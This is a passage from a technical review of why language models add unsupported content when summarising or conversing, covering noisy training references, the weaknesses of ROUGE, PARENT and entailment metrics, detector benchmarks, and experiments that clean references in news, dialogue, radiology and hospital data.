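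Several researchers propose that a model falls back on familiar text when the source gives it too little information. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* that an article's topic triggers wording typical of that topic, at the expense of the article's details. Van der Poel and colleagues looked for signs of this fallback in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They used XSum references in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. For BART, the average entropy was 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported words. The gap was smaller for a model trained from scratch, at 4.20 against 3.69.

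They take this as a possible sign that uncertain models default to frequent words. But a model that matched noisy references perfectly would show the same pattern. In the weekday example, the model is most uncertain immediately after "on", where seven days are equally probable, and this uncertainty is correct because the article doesn't give the day. High entropy can help locate unsupported content, but it can't show whether the references or the model caused it.

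A model that learned the distribution of its reference texts exactly and sampled from it would add unsupported content as often as the references do. GPT-2 added it more often in conversation, so exact learning can't explain the increase. Dziri and colleagues list exposure bias, the sensitivity of log loss to noise, sampling, and biases from internet text as possible causes, and leave the role of each to future work.

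Sampling might contribute to unsupported content. All three dialogue models used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, in this case 60%. For the first news agency, "on" reaches 60% by itself, so the model would add a day every time. In each of the three dialogue datasets, more than 60% of the references contained unsupported content, so a cut-off like this could make it even more common in the models' replies. However, real replies don't depend on one token, and nobody has tested this explanation. It would also be incomplete, because GPT-2 hallucinated far more often than CTRL with the same setting.

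## How scoring against references hides the fault

Developers train a model on most of a dataset's references, then score its output against the rest. If the references tend to include facts that aren't in the source, those facts count as part of the right answer, and a model can lose points for leaving them out.

### Counting shared words

The usual score for summaries has been ROUGE, which counts the words an output shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Each version has a precision P, the share of the output that matches the reference, and a recall R, the share of the reference that matches the output. The usual summary of the two is

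F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an article reports that a council has approved a bridge but doesn't give the day. The reference is either "Council approves new bridge on Thursday" or the same headline without its last two words. These are the ROUGE-1 scores of three possible outputs:

| Output | Reference names Thursday | Reference names no day |
|---|---|---|
| Council approves new bridge | 0.80 | 1.00 |
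| Council approves new bridge on Tuesday | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Council approves new bridge on Thursday | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When the reference names a day, the faithful headline scores lower than the one with the wrong day, because "on" matches even though "Tuesday" doesn't. A random guess averages 0.86 in that column. When the reference names no day, guessing lowers the score by more than it raises it in the other case, so it raises the average score only if more than seven in nine references include a day. On recall alone, which ROUGE originally measured, guessing never lowers the score. By contrast, a guessed first name brings no extra match with it, so it lowers the score unless it is right.

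ROUGE can also give a high score to a summary that gets the whole story wrong. In PtGen's summary of the Goldsmith article, his first name and party are wrong, and he has already been elected mayor. Maynez and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100 for this summary, while BertS2S, the best of their systems, averaged 38.4.

Across whole systems, ROUGE did not consistently track faithfulness. BertS2S had the highest average ROUGE-1 and the most faithful summaries, but the order was reversed among the three systems without pretraining. TranS2S had the highest ROUGE-1 of the three (32.3) and the fewest faithful summaries (20.7%), while PtGen had the lowest ROUGE-1 (30.0) and the most faithful summaries (24.7%). The ROUGE differences among those three were not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that ROUGE was little help in telling which of them was more faithful.

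### Giving credit for what is in the table

Dhingra and colleagues designed the PARENT score for data-to-text datasets with noisy references. They illustrate the problem with Michael Dahlquist, the drummer whose reference mentions the band Silkworm although his table does not. Three invented outputs give his name and dates but end differently. The first column of scores shows BLEU, a precision-based measure of word overlap that comes from translation.

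| Ending of the output | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first ending is false, but BLEU ranks it highest. ROUGE also scores it well above the third ending, which is correct and the most informative of the three.

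PARENT starts by estimating whether the table supports each phrase *g* in a text. In the simplest version, this weight w(g) is the share of the phrase's words that occur anywhere in the table. For phrases of *n* words, precision is

Pₙ = Σ [m(g) + (1 − m(g)) × w(g)] × c(g) / Σ c(g)

where the sums run over the phrases in the output, c(g) is how often a phrase occurs there, and m(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches. A phrase therefore earns full credit if it is in the reference, and otherwise earns whatever support the table gives it. "Washington" isn't in Dahlquist's reference, but it is in his table, so it counts as correct. "Grateful" is in neither and earns nothing.

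Recall has two parts. The first compares the output with the reference, weighting each phrase by its support in the table:

Rₙ(reference) = Σ k(g) × w(g) / Σ r(g) × w(g)

Here r(g) is how often the phrase occurs in the reference, and k(g) is the smaller of its counts in the reference and the output. "Silkworm" has a weight of zero, so an output loses nothing for omitting the word. The second part, R(table), is the average share of each table entry that appears in the output. PARENT averages Pₙ and Rₙ geometrically over phrases of one to four words to get P and R(reference), and then computes

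R = R(reference)^(1−λ) × R(table)^λ

PARENT = 2PR / (P + R)

The setting λ determines how much the table counts in recall. It averaged 0.6 on WikiBio.

To test the score, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 crowdworker choices between pairs of texts. Across four kinds of system, the correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.91 for PARENT and 0.52 for ROUGE. Across 13 settings of a single system, it was 0.76 for PARENT and −0.59 for ROUGE, so a developer who tuned that system by ROUGE would have tended to pick the worse versions. PARENT's agreement with the workers came mostly from its comparison with the table, since its average correlation over the two tests fell from 0.84 to 0.17 when the researchers removed the weights w(g).

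PARENT is much less reliable for individual texts. Given two outputs, it agreed with the worker's choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU. It still gives full precision credit for an unsupported phrase that happens to be in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system is very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" without having seen it. That is reasonable for the name of an obscure band, but a model can easily guess a weekday or the year of an election.

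### Comparing the output with the source

Tables and the texts about them share many words. A summary may paraphrase its article heavily, so checking it requires some judgement of meaning. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' labels for the XSum summaries:

| Score | Compares the summary with | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
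| ROUGE-1 | the reference | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | the reference | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | the article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | the article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning in context, so it can recognise a paraphrase. But it correlated with faithfulness no better than ROUGE-1 did, which suggests that the main problem is the reference, not ROUGE's crude matching. The entailment score is the probability, according to a classifier, that the article entails the summary. Its correlation with faithfulness was more than twice as high as that of either metric.

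A method that checks a summary against the article can still miss a hallucination. The question-answering method generates questions from the summary and checks whether a second model finds the same answers in the article. One summary had a "Star Wars actor James Davis" locked in a caravan. The method generated a question about who had been locked in a caravan, and the second model found the expected answer, "Davis", in the article. No question tested the words that the annotators had marked as hallucinated.

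For each article, Maynez and colleagues then kept whichever of the four systems' summaries had the highest entailment probability. The share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, and the share that were faithful or true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the change that made the summaries more faithful. After further training on the annotators' labels, the classifier chose faithful summaries 31.7% of the time, and ROUGE-1 fell only to 37.3. The method could only choose among the summaries the systems had produced, and more than two-thirds of those it chose still contained hallucinations.

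### Checking claim by claim

Many current methods break the output into smaller pieces before comparing it with the source. For example, a model might summarize the doctor's note about a three-day cough as "The patient has had a cough for three weeks and has no known allergies."

1. *Split.* A language model rewrites the summary as separate claims: the patient has a cough, the cough has lasted three weeks, and the patient has no known allergies.
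2. *Test.* A classifier or language model receives the note with each claim and decides whether the note supports it. The first claim passes and the other two fail.
3. *Aggregate.* The program combines the results. It can report the share of supported claims, here one in three, or fail the whole summary because at least one claim failed.

The second step can separate the two kinds of hallucination if the judge has more than two labels. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people label each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted (intrinsic), not mentioned (extrinsic) or supplementary. The answer then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences. The summary of the note would therefore be labelled "contradicted", and the final count would leave out the missing allergies.

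Failing an output for a single unsupported claim also penalises longer outputs. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of outputs with ten claims fail, and 33% of those with twenty. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims would produce the same failure rates for outputs that contain no errors. Splitting an output into claims also causes mistakes when one claim depends on another. For example, "it lasted three weeks" is unclear when separated from the mention of the cough.

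A system can pass any test that checks only for support by copying from the source. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a system could get a perfect entailment score by returning that sentence every time. They recommend combining entailment with a reference-based score such as ROUGE, but this makes the result depend on the noisy references again. The original version of Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark instead used two checks (Google DeepMind, 2024). A "quality judge" first disqualified responses that didn't properly address the user's request, then a "grounding judge" checked the rest against the document. Three language models acted as judges, and the benchmark averaged their scores.

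### How often the detectors are right

The early detectors did much worse on intrinsic hallucinations than on extrinsic ones. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, tested several on CNN/Daily Mail summaries and found that all of them struggled to detect any intrinsic hallucinations. Comparing a summary's words with the source's can often catch an added name, because the name doesn't appear in the source, but it can't catch a wrong combination of the source's own words.

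Newer detectors still make many errors on FaithBench, the set of difficult summaries with expert labels. In the version published in 2025, Bao and colleagues expanded the set to 750 summaries and tested more detectors, and the best balanced accuracy rose from 58% in the preprint to 62%. RAGAS, the program that scored 62%, breaks a summary into claims and uses GPT-4o to check them. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, it reached 56% with a simple prompt and 52% when asked to reason step by step.

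That gap may exaggerate the benefit of splitting. Bao and colleagues used disagreements among five detectors to choose which summaries to include. One of the five was GPT-4o judging whole summaries, so the selection favoured cases that were hard for that method. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector labelled consistent.

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions with supplied documents, some as long as 94,000 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, had the best F1, at 0.69. It caught 82% of the hallucinated answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with about 65% for a detector that passed every answer. After training, individual human annotators were right about 77% of the time, so the final labels combine several votes.

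Chen and colleagues also found that a detector's accuracy varied with the dataset and with document length, which matters when reading an advertised score. A detector fine-tuned on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, reached an F1 of 0.996 there, but the same kind of detector reached only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the hallucinations arose naturally. F1 for the Claude judge fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and for the fine-tuned detector from 0.73 to 0.50.

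Some of the apparent errors are errors in the labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check two older sets of news summaries. The models matched the existing labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the label did not all agree. When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one set and 55 of 63 in the other. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them, and they did not recheck cases where the models and the label all agreed. Even so, a language model with a clear prompt now seems to judge short, ordinary news summaries fairly well. The results on TRIVIA+ and FaithBench show how much less accurate such judges can be when the documents are long or the errors subtle.

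It takes less work to use the model's own uncertainty as a warning sign than to check its output against the source. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 measures of this uncertainty with three small open models and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

### Rates for recent models

Two public leaderboards report how often recent models stick to a source they are given. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Each model has to summarise an article using only the information in it, without inferring anything. Vectara's own detection model then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so the leaderboard lists them separately.

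The second leaderboard is a revised version of FACTS Grounding with new judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of long responses that passed. The table combines these figures and Vectara's with two later reports. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces Vectara's numbers from May 2026, and a newsletter by Doroshenko gives the leading FACTS score from March.

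| Model | Date of figures | Vectara: summaries with hallucinations | FACTS Grounding: responses that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late 2025 | – | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | Late 2025 | over 10% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 13.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | – | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | – | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 10.4% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 10.6% | – |
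| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 12.0% | – |

These figures are somewhat old, as developers have since released newer models. They also don't improve steadily with capability. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at Vectara's relaunch, 3.3%, while several of the strongest reasoning models exceeded 10%. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor.

The two columns measure different things. A FACTS response can presumably still fail for not answering the request, as in the original version, so a 74% pass rate does not mean that 26% of responses contained hallucinations. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) uses a third measure, a language-model judge with human-annotated examples in its prompt, and reports a different figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hallucination rate of 6.65%.

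Detector errors make the absolute rates hard to trust. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 8% of faithful ones. A model that hallucinates in 5% of its summaries would be measured at 11.6%, and one that hallucinates in 10% would be measured at 15.2%. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks and both rates are too high. Bao and colleagues offer some support for trusting the order more than the rates, since their experts' ranking of ten models broadly agreed with Vectara's earlier leaderboard.

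Neither leaderboard's headline figure separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. Vectara's detector gives each summary a single score, and FACTS Grounding reports a single accuracy per model. To find out whether cleaner references had reduced extrinsic hallucination, a developer would have to label the outputs separately.

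## Experiments that change the references or the source

The comparisons of datasets and models suggest that noisy references teach a model to add unsupported content. A more direct test is to remove that content from the training pairs and retrain the same model on the same task. Researchers have done this with X-ray reports, news summaries, conversations, hospital notes and answers to climate questions. Wherever they counted the model's unsupported additions before and after, the number fell, by anywhere from about 40% to more than 99%.

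### X-ray reports that mention earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, and much of what they write is about change, such as whether fluid has cleared or a shadow has grown. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, for 18 words that tend to signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". They found at least one of these words in 76.3% of the reports. Some uses are harmless because they don't imply an earlier scan. For example, "emphysematous changes" describes the state of the lungs. But a system trained on single images learns from many reports that compare the source image with an earlier one missing from the source.

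Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, measured the effect with RadTex, a system in which one part of the network processes the image and another part, trained on log loss, writes the report. In 43.0% of its reports, RadTex referred to an earlier study that it had never received. The researchers then deleted every training sentence that contained "prior" or "compar" (which covers "compared" and "comparison") and retrained the system from scratch. References to earlier studies fell by 99.8%, which would leave them in fewer than one report in a thousand.

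Quigley and colleagues used the same keyword search to choose which sentences to delete and to count references to earlier scans in the output. Their result therefore shows that RadTex almost stopped using those keywords, but the model could still imply an earlier scan in other words. Ramesh and colleagues found "unchanged" in 28.5% of the MIMIC-CXR reports and "stable" in 19.0%, and the keyword search would match neither word. A sample report from the cleaned system describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" collection of fluid. Quigley and colleagues did not report how often such wordings occur, so the rate of invented comparisons after cleaning is unknown.

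But the deletion also lowered a standard score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%. The score is the F1 between the conditions named in the generated reports and those named in the radiologists' reports. It probably fell because a sentence such as "compared with the prior study, the effusion has grown" also states that the patient has an effusion (fluid around the lung). Deleting the sentence removes a finding that is visible in the image along with the comparison that isn't. The part of the network that processes images did slightly better after the cleaning, though, and its score for detecting nine conditions rose from 78.7 to 79.3 out of 100.

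Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons and keep the findings. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two methods. In one, a classifier flagged sentences with comparisons and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a smaller model labelled each word "keep" or "remove". The smaller model agreed better with the human editors about which words to remove, with an F1 of 0.84 against 0.56 for GPT-3. However, this measure penalises a good rewrite if it changes more words than necessary. Rewriting the whole collection with GPT-3 would also have cost an estimated $16,560, even with the classifier selecting sentences. The researchers therefore used the smaller model, which cut the number of comparison words in the collection by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

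Removing single words can damage a report in other ways. In one example, a radiologist wrote that a mass might be an after-effect of radiation, but that a recurrence of cancer was also possible. The program deleted the harmless explanation and the word "recurrence", leaving the second half as "however, of malignancy cannot be excluded". Rewriting can introduce false statements. Ramesh and colleagues told their medical editors to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. An editor working from the text alone can't tell whether the heart is normal or enlarged and has to guess, and a wrong guess goes into the training data.

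They then retrained an existing report system on the edited collection. On 2,192 test images, its reports matched expert-edited ones slightly better on every clinical measure. They say it also makes far fewer references to earlier scans, but they give only examples, not a count. The system is also a weak test of learning, because it builds each report from existing reports or sentences that match the image. If the collection contains fewer references to earlier scans, the system's reports will too, whatever it has learned.

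### Leaving out the noisy examples

Developers can also drop a training pair if its reference fails a test. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used a program that finds names, such as those of people, places and organisations. They deleted any reference sentence containing a name that had no match in the article. XSum's references are one sentence long, so deleting that sentence removed the whole pair. The filter removed 34% of XSum's training pairs, 7% of those in Newsroom, another news collection, and 0.1% of those in CNN/Daily Mail.

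They fine-tuned BART on each dataset before and after filtering. For XSum, the share of names in the summaries that don't appear in the article fell from 6.4% to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1 barely changed, from 45.6 to 45.4. In one case, the article described a study of coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands, and the model trained on unfiltered data compared them with people in the UK, which the article never mentions. After filtering, the model's summary named no country.

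As with RadTex, the same tool did the cleaning and the measuring. Nan and colleagues also tested both models only on articles whose references had passed the filter, which may be why even the model trained on unfiltered data added so few names. The filter has two large gaps. It ignores dates and numbers, so a reference whose only unsupported detail is "2016" stays in the training set. It also accepts a name if any significant word in the name appears in the article. It would accept "Laura Atherton", which a summariser wrote instead of the mountain biker's real name, Rachel Atherton, because the surname matches.

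Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, removed a whole section of the training set for ClimateGPT, a model that answers questions about climate change using passages retrieved from scientific papers and reports. In part of the fine-tuning data, people who weren't climate experts had written answers and listed the web pages they used. A program later picked passages from those pages to serve as the source. For the open-ended questions in this part, the passages supported only 43% of the claims in the reference answers.

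The researchers fine-tuned the model again without this part of the data and used GPT-4o to check each claim in its answers to 334 test questions. The share of claims that the retrieved passages supported rose from 30% to 57%. The part they removed also contained about 1,000 examples in which the source supported 91% of the claims, so the share rose even though they had discarded some good data.

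When ClimateGPT answered without any passages, the passages it would have received still supported 25% of its claims, because the answers and the passages dealt with the same subject. Supplying the passages raised this only to 30%, so the model was hardly using them. After the noisy examples were removed from the training data, the figures were 27% without passages and 57% with them. This fits the idea that noisy references give a model too little practice in using its source.

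Training on well-supported examples also helped. The training data included tasks such as summarising or extracting information from a text in the prompt, where the source supported 90% of the claims. When the researchers removed these tasks too, the share of supported claims fell from 57% to 49%.

The absolute figures may be too low because GPT-4o was a strict judge. On a separate set of climate claims paired with evidence, it accepted only 20.6% of the pairs that people labelled as supported. The improvement is better established. A different detector found no hallucinations in 34% of the new model's answers, up from 6%, and on a second dataset about climate policy, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 58%. Thulke and colleagues did not test whether the answers had become less useful, and they acknowledge that some users might want an extra detail such as a year.

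### Rewriting the references

Filtering works less well in conversation, because deleting a reply leaves a gap in the exchange. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had ten trained crowdworkers edit the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers replaced anything the supplied passage did not support with information that it did, and were told to paraphrase the passage rather than copy it. If the passage did not answer a question, they had to acknowledge this in the reply and include something relevant from the passage.

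In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original reply is "I absolutely love to surf". In the edited version, the wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and can't surf, then describes what surfers do. Where an edit made the user's next message incoherent, the workers changed that too. Across 5,649 conversations, they edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the user's messages. New workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% of them faithful, compared with only 20.9% of replies in the original dataset.

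The researchers fine-tuned one version of T5, a pretrained model from Google, on the original conversations and another on the edited ones. Three people judged each of 200 replies from each version. Unsupported content appeared in 55.8% of the replies after training on the original references and in 23.2% after training on the edited ones, although the edited training set was a third as large. The judges also rated the faithful replies from the version trained on edited conversations as more cooperative (3.63 against 2.97 on a scale from 1 to 4) and more engaging (2.33 against 1.72). Unlike CTRL's gains in the earlier tests, this improvement did not reduce cooperativeness.

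Because the test conversations came from the edited dataset, the model trained on the originals may have been at a disadvantage. But the benefit also appeared on other conversations. Each row of the next table compares a T5 model trained on a dataset's own references with one trained on the edited Wizard of Wikipedia. The figures are the percentages of replies that people judged to contain unsupported content.

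| Test conversations | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the edited references |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia (original) | 48.0 | 24.2 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4 | 41.0 |

On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the model trained on the edited references was still more faithful, even though it had never trained on conversations from the test dataset. However, judges found its faithful replies less cooperative on both datasets. The workers also gave the wizard a new role, a bot with no hobbies or childhood, so the experiment changed the character that the model imitates as well as the amount of noise. The change of character probably accounts for a good part of the benefit, because more than half of the unsupported content in the original replies was remarks about the speaker.

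Editing references by hand would take far too long for large collections of hospital records, so *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* automates it. The task is to summarise a patient's hospital stay. The reference is the "brief hospital course" section of the discharge summary, and the source is all the earlier notes. A stay has 29 notes on average, and they contain only about 60% of the medical terms in the reference.

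No examples of corrected references existed, so the researchers made some in reverse:

1. They took the reference sentences that the notes already supported.
2. They trained a model to corrupt these sentences by deleting stretches of text and swapping in medical terms from similar sentences.
3. They trained a second model, the reviser, to recover the original sentence from the corrupted one and the relevant notes.
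4. They gave the reviser the 595,300 reference sentences that the notes did not support. It wrote ten candidates for each, and an automatic score picked one.

One unsupported sentence stated that a patient was coughing and received two cough medicines, neither of which appeared in the matching notes. The revised sentence kept the cough, dropped the medicines and added that the patient was on a breathing machine, a detail from the notes.

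The researchers then trained the same kind of summariser on several versions of the references. "Coverage" in the table is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that the summary included. All figures are percentages.

| References used for training | Medical terms not in the notes | Sentences the notes entail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Poorly supported references left out | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
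| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, staying close to the notes | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Filtering halved the unsupported terms but slightly reduced coverage, while rewriting removed most of them and increased coverage. In a collection this noisy, a filter has to discard a lot of useful text. Filtering had worked earlier on large, comparatively clean news datasets, where plenty of text remained afterward.

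The human evaluation was much smaller and less decisive. One clinician rated summaries of ten hospital stays from 1 to 5. Average consistency with the notes was 1.5 with the original references, 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with the freer rewriting, so most of the improvement came from filtering alone. For one stay, the model trained on the original references invented the last four of its six sentences. Rewriting scored lowest for coherence, at 2.7, compared with 3.5 for the original references, probably partly because the reviser works on one sentence at a time, regardless of its place in the summary.

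Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested whether a few carefully cleaned examples could be enough to reduce hallucination. The references were doctors' instructions for patients leaving hospital, and the source was the brief hospital course. Two medical students in their final stage of training marked 286 hallucinations in 100 of these texts. The doctors could draw on other notes or unrecorded information, so most of the marked passages were not mistakes. The researchers removed or replaced these passages and fine-tuned Llama 2 on either the original 100 texts or the cleaned ones.

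The students then marked the models' summaries for 20 new patients, without being told which model had written each one. Llama 2 produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on the original references and 1.55 after training on the cleaned ones. It left out about the same number of key facts in both cases, 3.77 and 3.73. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries.

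Twenty patients are too few to establish the size of this effect. The number of hallucinations varied so much between summaries that the difference between the two sets is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the sets are treated as independent. The labels also involved a good deal of judgement, since both students independently marked only a little over half of the final hallucinations in the doctors' texts. The result is more convincing alongside the larger experiments than by itself.

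### Supplying what the writer had

All these repairs remove content from the reference that the source doesn't support. Another approach is to leave the reference unchanged and add the missing information to the source, which in radiology means giving the model the earlier scan.

*MAIRA-2* (2024) describes a radiology system that receives the current image, the patient's earlier study if there is one, and the "Comparison" section of the report, which lists earlier examinations. The researchers also trained a version without the earlier study and the Comparison section. They used a language model to find reports that described a change over time, because it can recognise more wordings than a search for the strings "prior" and "compar".

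The version trained without this information still described changes in close to 75% of its reports, about the same rate as in the dataset. The full system learned from the same reports, but described changes much less often when the researchers withheld the earlier study in testing. Its reports were also better than the restricted version's on every quality measure.

This is what we would expect from log loss. Suppose radiologists describe a change whenever an earlier scan exists, 75% of patients have one, and nothing else in the input shows which patients do. Without the earlier scans, the model with the lowest loss describes a change in 75% of reports, regardless of the patient. When the source includes the earlier scans, the model with the lowest loss describes a change for every patient who has an earlier scan and no others. The references and the training objective are the same, but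 the model can now learn when to include a comparison. It can also learn what to write, because the change is visible in the two images.

Text systems could use the same repair. Thulke and colleagues suggest searching for a passage to support each claim in a noisy reference and adding it to the source, instead of discarding the example. If the search finds none, a language model could write one. They have not tested either idea. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overcounted hallucinations in the doctors' texts because they used only the brief hospital course as the source, partly to spare the annotators from reading everything. Other notes from the same stay would have supported some of the marked passages.

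Adding the missing source to the input preserves the most information, but it isn't always possible. The details may exist only in the writer's memory, such as facts about a crowdworker's childhood pet or something a doctor learned at the bedside and never recorded. In XSum, the missing source is often the reference sentence itself, which was taken out of the article, and putting it back would let the model copy it. If the added material won't always be available when the system is in use, the model also needs training examples that lack it.

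When nothing can be added to the source, the choice between deleting and rewriting unsupported text depends on how much clean text deleting would leave. Dropping a third of XSum's pairs still left 135,155 for training and hardly affected ROUGE. Dropping sentences from X-ray reports somewhat reduced clinical accuracy, and filtering the hospital summaries reduced coverage. Rewriting keeps more of the supported content, but an automatic rewriter can damage the flow or add errors, and careful human editing is slow. Marking the hallucinations in 100 patient summaries took each of the two students 30 hours.

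### How much hallucination survives clean references

In four of the experiments, the researchers measured unsupported content in both the references and the output. The table gives the figures before and after cleaning. For the hospital-course summaries, it uses the version in which the researchers replaced unsupported sentences with sentences from the notes, because those references contain no unsupported terms by the researchers' measure.

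| Experiment | What was counted | In the references | In the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues, XSum | Names not in the article | 21% → 0% | 6.4% → 1.8% |
| *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* | Medical terms not in the notes | about 40% → 0% | 36.8% → 5.4% |
| Dziri and colleagues | Replies with unsupported content | 71.4% → 5.6% | 55.8% → 23.2% |
| Hegselmann and colleagues, Llama 2 | Hallucinations per summary | 2.86 → 0 | 2.60 → 1.55 |

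The output improved by 72% and 85% in the two experiments where a program did the counting, and by 58% and 40% in the two where people did. Part of this gap arises because a program that searches for names or medical terms checks only for the kind of addition that the cleaning removed, while a person can notice any unsupported claim.

Dziri and colleagues evaluated the same models with an automatic critic and with human judges. The critic classed 46.5% of replies as hallucinated before cleaning and 4.3% after, while the human judges classed 55.8% and 23.2% as hallucinated. The critic was trained on original replies as examples of hallucination and mostly on edited replies as examples of faithfulness, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the edited replies, which a model trained on them would share. The human figures deserve more weight, and by that measure the model still added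 unsupported content about four times as often as its references did.

So leftover noise in the references can't account for most of the remaining unsupported content. Earlier training on noisy references doesn't seem to explain it either. When the researchers trained T5 on the original conversations and then the edited ones, 20.9% of its replies contained unsupported content, slightly less than with the edited conversations alone. With 200 replies from each model, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the earlier training did lasting harm.

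Hegselmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 five example summaries in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. It produced 14 hallucinations in 20 summaries with the original examples, 8 with the cleaned ones, and 9 with no examples. These counts are small, but they suggest that the noisy examples added hallucinations and that the cleaned ones only brought GPT-4 back to its usual rate. Cleaning the references this way can't remove hallucinations that a model would produce without any references.

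Cleaning the references reduced unsupported statements in Llama 2's 20 summaries from 49 to 27, while statements that contradicted the source went from 3 to 4. Similarly, Seethakantha and colleagues found that fine-tuning on noisy references increased unsupported statements but not contradictions.

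## Training and decoding methods that tolerate noisy references

Cleaning references requires a reliable way to find unsupported text and often many hours of expert work. Developers who have neither can keep the noisy references and change how they train the model or decode its output.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

In Gigaword, the headlines with the highest loss mostly contained facts missing from the article, so Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which ignores such headlines late in training:

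1. Train the model on everything with ordinary log loss.
2. Continue training, but record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff above which the highest share *c* of them lies.
3. Set the loss of any example above the cutoff to zero, so that it no longer changes the parameters. Update the cutoff every 10,000 examples.

The first stage matters because a new model assigns low probability to almost every headline, so its losses can't separate noisy headlines from clean ones. This stage also lets the model learn fluent wording from headlines that later training excludes.

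Their Proposition 1 gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Let *r* be the distribution of the references, *t* the distribution that remains after removing any share *c* of them, and *p* the model's distribution. Then

TV(r, p)² ≤ ½ KL(t ‖ p) + 2c + c²

The proof starts from the triangle inequality: the total variation distance from *r* to *p* is at most the distance from *r* to *t* plus the distance from *t* to *p*. The first distance is at most *c*, because *t* differs from *r* only by the removed share. The square of the second is at most ½ KL(t ‖ p), by Pinsker's inequality. Squaring the sum gives the bound, since total variation distance never exceeds 1.

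The earlier model missed 2% of the references, so its KL divergence from the full set was infinite. With *c* = 0.02, the proposition guarantees that its total variation distance from the full set is at most 0.20, compared with a true distance of 0.02.

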